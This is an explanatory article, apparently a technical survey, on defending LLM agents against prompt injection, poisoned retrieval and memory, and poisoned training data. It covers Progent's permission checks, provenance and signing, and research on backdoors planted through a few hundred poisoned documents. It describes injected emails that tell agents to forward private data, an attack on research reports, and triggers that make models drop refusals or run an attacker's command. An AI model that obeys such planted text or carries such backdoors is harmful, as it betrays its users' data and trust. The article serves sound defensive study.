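# Defences against harmful outputs and poisoned data in LLM agents, beyond permissions on actions

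## What a permission check on an agent's actions can and cannot see

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as an email client or a search engine, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives a final answer. People use agents to sort their inboxes, write software, book travel and research questions on the web. An agent can cause harm through its actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, or through what it writes, if someone relies on a false summary or a slanted recommendation.

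A common safeguard against harmful actions is the action permission, a rule outside the model that allows or blocks a tool call based on its name and arguments. Such a rule does not check the text the agent writes, the documents it relies on or the model's training data. Other safeguards cover these. Some record where data came from or screen it before training. Others inspect the trained model, weigh the documents an agent retrieves, protect its memory, or check its answer before a person or a program uses it.

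### The agent loop and the ways data enters it

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write the agent loop as a five-line algorithm. The user supplies a query, and at each step the model takes the latest observation and produces an output. If the output is a tool call (a structured request with a tool's name and arguments), a program outside the model runs it, and the result becomes the next observation. Otherwise, the loop ends and the program gives the text to the user. The number of steps is capped so that the loop always ends.

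At each step, the model reads the agent's context, which *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the user's task together with every earlier action and observation. Once the agent opens a stranger's email, the email therefore stays in the same text as the user's instructions for the remaining steps. Much of the context comes from retrieval, which fetches documents from the web or a database. Some comes from memory, which is text that the agent saves in one session and reads in a later one.

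Before an agent runs, training has fixed the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine its output. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Pretraining builds a first model from an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts that model on a smaller set of labelled examples, and reinforcement learning adjusts it again with ranked outputs. The finished model then answers queries, a phase called inference. An attacker can tamper with the training data or with the text the model reads at inference. Poisoned training data does longer-lasting damage because it changes the parameters and so affects the model wherever it runs, whereas a poisoned web page affects only the agents that read it.

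The best-known attack at inference is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model in data the agent reads. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the day's unread emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to an outside address. Language models often fail to tell instructions from data, so the agent may comply. Some injections need a tool that the task does not, such as a payment tool when the task is to write a summary. Others only change the input to a tool the task already uses, such as the wording of a post the user asked for. He and colleagues consider the second kind harder to stop, because taking tools away does not help.

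An attacker can also use instruction-free manipulation, giving the agent false, selective or misleading information and relying on the agent's ordinary reasoning to produce the result the attacker wants.

### How Progent checks a tool call

Progent is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a particular tool under set conditions on the arguments. A condition can require an exact value, a number below some limit or a match with a text pattern, or it can accept anything. Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks every call that matches no rule. A blocked call normally returns an error message with the reason, so that the agent can try another way to do the task. No language model is involved in the decision, and the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

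Shi and colleagues explain Progent with an example. A user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The instructions are to post a summary of the user's recent emails to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent looks up the user's Slack handle, which is alice, and reads the twenty latest emails. One of them contains an injected order to forward the inbox to an outsider. An unprotected agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary, so the user sees the task completed and may not notice the theft. Progent's policy at that point has four allow rules, which cover the original email search, reading twenty recent emails, looking up the handle, and calling `send_slack_msg` with `to=alice` and any message body. No rule allows `send_email`, so the check blocks the forwarding but allows the Slack message.

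Writing such a policy by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts the first one from the user's request, before any outside text has arrived, and proposes changes as results come in. These changes are open to attack, since an email containing injected instructions might lead the model to add `send_email`. Progent guards against this by comparing the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that P allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, tests whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P). If so, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect at once. Otherwise, the change would allow at least one new call and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

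Progent reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal, on two benchmarks. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tasks and plants injections in the tool results, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios. The agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

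These tests deliberately used a lax setting in which the approver accepted every update that widened the policy. The headline figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o, now an old model, drafts policies without any protection from the approval step. A policy drafted once from the user's request and never changed already cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every update that widened it, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates widened the policy, so the reviewing would not have taken long.

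That is a strong result for what the benchmarks measure. But both centre on tool calls, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, and neither contains long research reports. A false sentence in a summary would hardly affect either score.

### The same task with a false email

A small change to the running example brings out the difference. What follows is an illustration and was not part of Progent's tests.

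Suppose one of the twenty emails appears to come from a colleague and falsely says that Thursday's supplier review is cancelled. The sender wants the user to miss the meeting, but the email contains no injected order. The agent includes the false claim in its summary, then calls `send_slack_msg` with `to=alice` and a body that includes it.

The check lets the message through because the tool has an allow rule, the recipient is alice, and the rule accepts any body. The email asked for no new tool, so the solver had no widening of permissions to catch. The user stays at their desk on Thursday even though every part of Progent worked as designed.

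Progent's rules can match text patterns, so a developer could reject messages whose body contains web addresses or account numbers. But "the review is off" has the same form whether it is true or false, so a rule that blocks only the false version would have to contain the fact that the review is going ahead. The language model that drafts the rules could add that fact only if it had access to it, and its information about the meeting comes from the same inbox.

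### What falls outside the rules

The agent's final answer is the clearest example of what a permission check on actions misses. In Progent, Shi and colleagues apply a policy to tool calls but don't check the finished text returned to the user. They acknowledge this and place attacks on text outputs outside their scope. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, also excludes "text-to-text" attacks, in which the attacker succeeds through generated text alone, such as by manipulating an agent into writing a biased review of a scientific paper.

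In the Slack illustration, the harm comes from free text inside a permitted call, but it can also come from the agent's choice among permitted values. An agent that books hotels needs permission to book any hotel that meets the user's requirements. If the attacker owns one of these hotels and plants a description that makes the agent favour it, the task's permissions still allow the booking. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop such preference manipulation, because the attack stays within the least privilege the task requires.

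AttriGuard reruns the agent on a version of the outside text that it has stripped of its power to command, and blocks any tool call that disappears or changes substantially in the rerun. In He and colleagues' tests, it stopped every attack prepared without regard to the defence. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, succeeded 6.6% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5. But the stripping is meant to preserve information that the task needs, such as a notice about a meeting, so the false summary would probably survive the rerun.

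Read-only retrieval is a different kind of gap, because broad access is allowed on purpose. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, since agents need them to plan. This is sensible if one considers only actions, because reading a page changes nothing outside the agent, but it also lets poisoned documents in. Luo and colleagues study deep research agents, which search the web for tens or hundreds of rounds and then write a report with citations. These agents mostly read, and the harm comes mainly from the content of their reports.

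Luo and colleagues review an attack called WARP, which changes about 13 words on a single web page that research agents already retrieve often, such as a forum thread. In simulations with open-source research agents, the altered page turned up in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports cited it. A citation does not prove that the report's conclusion changed, but the attacker got the page cited without any tool call that a permission check would have refused. In their own experiment, Luo and colleagues changed the top recommendation in some reports by planting a made-up evaluation metric. As with WARP, the planted text contained no instruction.

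Luo and colleagues explain that permission systems work best when a developer or a drafting model can settle what the agent may do before it reads anything untrusted. A research agent, however, is useful because it changes its plan in response to what it reads. They conclude that privilege control can protect actions with side effects, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research. A rule could confine the agent to a list of trusted sites, but the agent would then miss everything it might have found elsewhere.

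Permission checks can also miss harmful behaviour that a model learned in training. Progent assumes that the attacker cannot alter the model, and it applies its rules only when the model asks for a tool. If poisoned training data has taught the model to praise a certain product or to write insecure code when some trigger appears, the result is ordinary text, which those rules do not check. The model that drafts the policies could have the same flaw. The solver would still catch later updates that widen permissions, but it compares each new policy only with the previous one, and an automatic setup accepts the first draft without any comparison.

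### The claim that every effect passes through a tool call

Shi and colleagues justify their focus on tool calls by saying that "all external effects of an agent occur through them". If so, the gaps above would matter much less, because an answer that triggers no tool call would have no external effect. Luo and colleagues describe the report as a research agent's only outlet to the outside world, which is nearly the opposite claim.

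The disagreement is largely about what counts as an effect. Progent deals with effects that software carries out, such as moving money out of an account or deleting a file, and the claim nearly holds for those. One exception can occur when the answer is displayed. If the text contains a link to an image, the program that shows the text may fetch the image automatically, and the link's address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. This can happen without a tool call by the agent. Luo and colleagues include it among the attacks on research reports. Another exception occurs when Progent runs as a proxy, which spares users from changing the agent's code. Tools built into the agent then bypass the check, as Shi and colleagues concede.

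A developer could bring the final answer under the permission check by turning it into a tool call, say `give_answer(text)`. A rule could then block the image link by rejecting text that contains a web address. This would not stop the false meeting notice, because the rule for `give_answer` has to accept whatever text a task might need, just as the Slack rule had to accept any body. The check is limited by what a rule can express about a piece of text, and that limit is the same for every channel.

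The reply also leaves out people who act on what the agent writes. If a manager cancels an order after reading a false summary, the cancellation is an external effect with real costs, and no program between the agent and its tools could have blocked it. The claim is a sound reason to put action controls at the tool call, but it is too narrow as a description of how agents affect the world.

### Where permissions still contain the damage

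Permissions remain useful against poisoned data because the check does not depend on what led the model to attempt a call. It works the same way whether the cause is an injected instruction, a false document, a planted memory or even a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger makes the agent send files to a stranger, a rule that fixes the recipient still blocks the message.

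Permissions can also limit the effects of a false belief. For example, an agent might read a forged notice and conclude that a supplier has changed banks. If the payment rule allows payments only to the supplier's old account, the agent can't send money to the new one.

This protection depends on where the values in the rules come from. In Progent's running example, the policy at first allows Slack messages to anyone, then narrows to the handle a tool returns. Narrowing needs no approval, so if someone had tampered with the tool's result, the check would have allowed messages only to the wrong person.

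Approval can fail when the user tells the agent to do what an email says, as in the running example. AttriGuard excludes this kind of delegation from its scope when an attacker can edit the to-do list and the list fully determines the harmful action, since the attacker can then add an item. Progent would flag any new tool as a widening of permissions, but the person asked to approve it would see a request that matches the list and may therefore approve it by mistake. Shi and colleagues count mistaken approvals and ambiguous tasks among Progent's limits.

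Containment cannot prevent harm caused by the agent's answer itself. An agent permitted only to read and reply is about as restricted as a useful agent can be, yet it can still deliver a biased peer review or a report that recommends the attacker's product.

### The OWASP lists and the incident record

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, maintains two lists that allow a broader test of this boundary. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of its entries to a known incident. Respan, which sells security testing for agents, explains that the LLM list covers a model used as a component in an application, and the agentic list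 applies once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences.

The table classifies OWASP's entries by whether permission rules like Progent's, which check one tool call at a time, can address them. OWASP does not classify the entries this way.

| LLM list | Agentic list | Reach of an action permission |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse; Identity and Privilege Abuse | Most of the harm. Rules remove tools and arguments that the task does not need. Stolen credentials that someone uses outside the agent escape the check. |
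| Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | Part. Rules block calls outside the task, but not changed text or choices within it. |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure; Hidden Context Exposure | – | Part. Rules fix who receives a message, but not what an answer or a log reveals. |
| – | Unexpected Code Execution | Part. Rules can withhold the tool that runs code. Once they allow it, the code is free text. |
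| Data and Model Poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning; Rogue Agents | Part. Rules block forbidden calls whatever their cause. The false belief or trained behaviour remains. |
| Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Part. Rules limit calls to a compromised tool, but do not examine the code behind its name. |
| – | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; Cascading Failures | Part. Rules limit each agent's next action, but not whether the message it received was genuine. |
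| Unbounded Consumption | – | Little. Rules on single calls do not add up calls or spending. |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | Little. A similarity search selects the text after the check has allowed the call. |
| Improper Output Handling | – | Little. Another program displays or runs the text after it has left the agent. |
| Misinformation | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None. The harm lies in what a person or program comes to believe. |

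A second reason to place Human-Agent Trust Exploitation at the bottom is that it covers confident, polished explanations that lead operators to approve harmful actions, and Progent relies on approval whenever a policy widens.

Steve Wilson, the founder of the LLM list, argues in the OWASP (2026) release that security should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what systems can "access, decide and do". Permissions work well for controlling what an agent can access and do, but they do little to control what it decides is true.

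The 2026 edition also offers some evidence of how much that omission matters. Earlier editions ranked risks by a vote among practitioners, but this time the project checked the vote against a record of actual incidents. In an account published by ReversingLabs, a software security company, Wilson said that the project had gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its classifiers found 6,639 of them, about 86%, detailed enough to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor that quotes the document at length.

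The practitioners' vote and the record differed most on misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Misinformation ranked near the top in the record but near the bottom in the vote. Because the vote counted for more, it rose only from ninth to seventh.

Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. It ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but a low incident count could also mean the risk is overrated. The misinformation figure may be biased too, since outsiders can easily notice and report wrong answers,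 while a quiet theft of data may never reach any database.

The vote and the record agreed on Excessive Agency, the entry that permissions address most directly, and that entry rose from sixth to third. The record therefore gives no reason to spend less on permissions. It does suggest that practitioners underrate wrong answers, the only failure on the LLM list that a permission check does nothing to prevent.

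## Recording and verifying where data and models come from

Permission checks don't detect whether someone has altered the model or its data. An attacker may have changed a file in a training set, or replaced the model on the server that distributes it, long before the agent's first tool call. The earliest safeguard against this is provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what people and programs have done to it since.

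### Making and checking a provenance record

The record starts with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one character gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A publisher can therefore compute h = H(x) for a file x, and anyone who later receives a file x′ can check whether it matches the original by testing whether H(x′) = h.

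This test offers little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, so the publisher adds a digital signature. The publisher holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. A program uses the private key and the hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. A model usually consists of many files, so the publisher lists all their hashes in a manifest and signs that.

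Users still need to know whose key to trust. Sigstore, a free signing framework, handles this by tying each signature to a login account. It also records identities and signatures in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. To check a model, a user supplies the signature, the identity they expect and the service that confirmed that identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

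A timestamp shows when something was signed. Keys expire and get stolen, and a stolen key's signatures are good only if they were made before the theft. The signer's computer can write any date, so an independent service or a public log has to record the time. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, had no definitive way to tell whether signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, predated the expiry of their keys. On Maven Central, a large registry of Java software, 16.8% of the files whose keys had expired appeared to have been signed after the expiry date.

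Data and models also change legitimately before they reach the user, such as when someone removes duplicates from a dataset, or fine-tunes a model and then compresses it. Each change needs a record of the input's hash, the program and settings used, and the output's hash. If each output hash matches the input hash of the next step, a user can trace the chain back to the original. If a record is missing, they can't, even when the files at both ends of the chain have valid signatures.

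Finally, the program that loads the file recomputes the hashes and stops if any differ. Checking only at download would miss a change someone makes later on the user's own server. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) quotes Google engineer Mihai Maruseac's advice to sign a model after training and "verify it every time you use it".

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset maker finds a small text file on a website, adds its link and SHA-256 hash to a list, and signs the list. A year later, the site's owner lets the domain name expire. A stranger buys it and puts a different file at the same address. To keep the example easy to check, the two files differ only by a full stop.

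| Time | Text at the link | SHA-256 begins with |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| Download | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

The download program hashes the file it received, finds that the result differs from the listed hash, and discards the file. The stranger can't fix the mismatch by editing the list, because that would invalidate the signature. If the list had contained only links, the program would have accepted the new file without warning.

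The program cannot tell why the file changed. If the original owner had corrected the punctuation, the result would have been the same.

### Datasets distributed as lists of links

Many large image datasets are lists of links and captions, because storing and redistributing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that this lets an attacker swap pictures after the dataset's maker has looked at them, which they called split-view poisoning. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of links.

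They also bought some of the expired domains and logged incoming requests, without serving any altered pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To estimate the damage, they trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, about 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. They checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

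After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (two Conceptual Captions collections and four from LAION) published SHA-256 hashes of the image contents. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, an option to verify hashes. But three more link-based datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, did not include hashes.

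One reason may be that strict checking discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A hash check would have discarded more than 60% of the images still online to exclude any that an attacker had changed. Using perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the expected perceptual hash.

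Hosting files instead of linking to them avoids the problem of changing links, and large hosts already compute hashes. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify a dataset on Hugging Face, the biggest public site for models and datasets, and a staff member replied that the site stores such files under their SHA-256 hash. Dataset documentation does not always include these hashes. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a test in which researchers uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and to Kaggle, another large host. The metadata that Hugging Face generated had a placeholder instead of each file's hash. Kaggle gave a single hash for the whole archive, computed with MD5, an old function for which attackers can construct two different files with the same hash.

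Checking hashes is routine when publishers provide them. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) collected 7,209 files from 37 releases and found published hashes for 5,935 of them, all of which matched. For the rest, the compilers recorded their own hashes. These let later users confirm that they have the same files as the compilers, but not that the compilers received what the publishers released.

Hashes are much less useful for recognising known poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a feed that gives web crawlers text with planted errors, such as a Python version that does not exist. The feed generates new text for every request. Among 2,000 collected documents, each error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared exactly once, so searching the web for an exact copy would lead only back to the source. A list of hashes of bad files would fail for the same reason.

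### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed a particular sequence of bytes, and that the bytes have not changed since. Linking the key to a person or company takes a further step, such as Sigstore's login. The signature does not show that the content is true or harmless, or even that the signer read it.

Many language models train on snapshots of Wikipedia that its operators release on a regular schedule. Suppose a stranger inserts a false statement into an article just before the operators take a snapshot. An editor removes it an hour later, but the snapshot still contains it. If the operators sign the snapshot, every later check of the signature will succeed despite the false statement, because the file is exactly what a trusted publisher released.

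Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could get bad edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They based the estimate on past edits, without changing any pages, and they acknowledge blocks on abusive accounts would lower the figure. Among 35 other language editions, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

The proposed remedy is to hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. On the paper's figures, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. This relies on people noticing the bad edits, so it would not help against subtle changes that readers take for legitimate ones.

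### Signing models

Signing tools for models have matured quickly. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs models of any format and size. NVIDIA now signs all of its own models in its online catalogue, and OpenSSF has built a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically as their authors upload them.

A signature on a model offers protection only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how server clusters fetch models, reports that verification at download is still a manual step.

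The only large count of signatures on Hugging Face is older, covering about two million changes that users made to model repositories in 2023. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that users had signed 0.1% of these changes, and only 23.9% of the signatures were valid. Hugging Face does not publish users' public keys, so the researchers could not find out why the others failed. Adoption may have grown since, but their comparison with other registries suggests that better tools alone will not make signing common. On Maven Central, which requires signatures, publishers had signed 97.1% of files. Docker Hub offers a dedicated signing tool but does not require its use, and the share there was 1.0%. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing in any of the registries.

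A signature protects only the files it covers, and publishers often sign a model's weights but not its configuration files or the templates that arrange the user's text before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through those unsigned files. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs would stop the attack, but publishers rarely do this because they expect to keep editing the templates.

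Verification is harder when someone converts a model after its maker has signed it. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A third party has often made this version, and the original signature doesn't cover the new file. The converter can sign it, but a dishonest converter can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

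The way to verify a converted model file is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai write the converted file as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where W is the original weights, θ the recipe, C the calibration data, M the other components such as the tokenizer, and E the computing environment. Reproducing Q exactly requires all five. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, 198 were suitable for the study, and none of those recorded the environment, for which the file format has no field.

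In a trial on four repositories, the published information alone reproduced none of the main target files, but adding two unstated settings was enough to recreate seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. People who convert models could therefore fix much of this problem with little effort. A perfect match would show only that the conversion was faithful, and the original model could still be poisoned.

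### Bills of materials and dataset documentation

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software. An AI bill of materials also lists a model's training datasets, base model, licence and known limitations. If a dataset is found to be poisoned, a company with good bills of materials can look up which of its models are affected.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using an OWASP tool that draws on each model's public page. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates completeness because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as the format version, that were present in every bill. Only 39% of the bills named any training dataset, and 10% had a safety assessment.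 Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text.

These figures measure what publishers write on their pages, not how many publishers issue bills of materials themselves. They may understate the documentation somewhat. Several fields, including intended use, were empty for every model, which suggests that the tool fails to extract them.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.92 million Hugging Face models, including rarely downloaded ones, and finds that only 7.1% declare their training datasets in the metadata. Of the 3,338 datasets in the same audit, 34.7% had no README file, the usual place to describe what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it.

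A completed list contains only its writer's claims. Erfan and colleagues mention tools that go further, such as AIBoMGen, which records hashes of the datasets during training and signs the result. The signature makes the list difficult to change afterwards, and the hashes let an auditor confirm that a given file was the one used.

### Content credentials for media

The main provenance standard for pictures, video and other media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest, known to users as content credentials, that records who or what made the file and how it has changed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that, to verify the file, a program computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If the file has lost its manifest, the program can sometimes use a watermark in the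 image to find a copy of the manifest on a server.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the specification guarantees only that a checker can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. The hash does not cover parts in an "exclusion range", so anyone can alter them without causing an error. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that an attacker can strip a manifest and attach a newly signed one with different claims. The new signature would also be valid, so a checker has to look at who signed too.

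In January 2025, the US Department of Defense's *CSI CONTENT CREDENTIALS* encouraged organisations to start preparing for the standard, though it called the field nascent. Manufacturers have adopted the standard unevenly. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to images edited with AI. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a broader rollout in August 2026, after which Adobe's applications automatically attach credentials to content created or edited with AI.

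Few images on the web have credentials so far. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running survey by a standards body for the news media, had found them in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. An agent that trusted only images with credentials would reject almost every image, and a lack of credentials is not a sign of tampering.

### Official guidance and law

Governments now recommend most of these methods. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued joint guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to track where data came from, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate later revisions. It also recommends access controls, encryption and regular risk assessment, and discusses both attacks from Carlini and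 colleagues' paper.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. For datasets downloaded from the web, the taxonomy describes the same basic defence as the worked example, in which the provider publishes hashes and the downloader checks them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), which draws on the NIST taxonomy, recommends signing datasets to protect against tampering with training data. It also lists private test sets and scans for poisoned data, since a signature cannot detect poison that was already there when the dataset was signed.

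Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique. A provider that only verified hashes would have little protection against a poisoned page that was already in the dataset when the dataset's maker computed the hashes.

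As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2, 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and until August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. Providers can find the date that binds them in the consolidated text of the Act.

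## Screening training data for poison

A valid hash or signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released, but the file may already have contained poison. To find such poison, developers screen the training set, scoring or reading each item and discarding suspicious ones before training. In recent experiments, attacks needed very few poisoned items, so a screen can miss only a few.

### How 250 documents can train in a backdoor

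Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and larger models train on more of them. Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. On that view, large models are hard to poison because an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison 0.1% of 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount.

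Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Because training teaches a model to predict the next token, a model that has seen enough of these documents produces gibberish after the trigger. Clean documents do little to correct this behaviour because they don't contain the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the extra clean data they train on.

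Souly and colleagues measured the effect as a rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

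Gibberish is a crude effect, so they also tested a more specific one, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they took a half-trained version of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the parameters, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

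The pattern held in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

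Further training on clean data slowly reduced the language switch's success rate over at least 1,700 additional steps. The speed of the decline varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

These experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current models, and tested only a few simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not train their poisoned pretrained models further into assistants or agents, so the figure of 250 applies to backdoors before any later training that might remove them.

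Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the test to a working agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including poisoned documents that linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

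With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, a kind of file path that can occur naturally in a user's request. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The smallest agent did so on 13.1% of prompts. When the trigger was a strange string of characters instead, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tasks.

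Hu and colleagues then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number that had been enough to cause gibberish. With the strange string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Teaching a model a precise action that survives later training therefore seems to need far more poison than making it produce gibberish. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents, so 1.4% may understate what that much poison can do.

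### The arithmetic of a screen

If an attacker plants n poisoned documents and a screen catches a share r of them, n(1 − r) remain. A screen that catches 90% of 250 documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. But if the attacker plants 2,500, the same screen leaves 250. To leave no more than 100, it would have to catch 96% of 2,500, or 99.6% of 25,000.

If a screen removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker must plant ten times as many to get the same number through. This is a substantial obstacle if each document requires a separate edit to a closely monitored encyclopedia, but a minor one if the attacker can generate thousands of pages with a language model and publish them on cheap websites, provided that the developer's crawler collects them.

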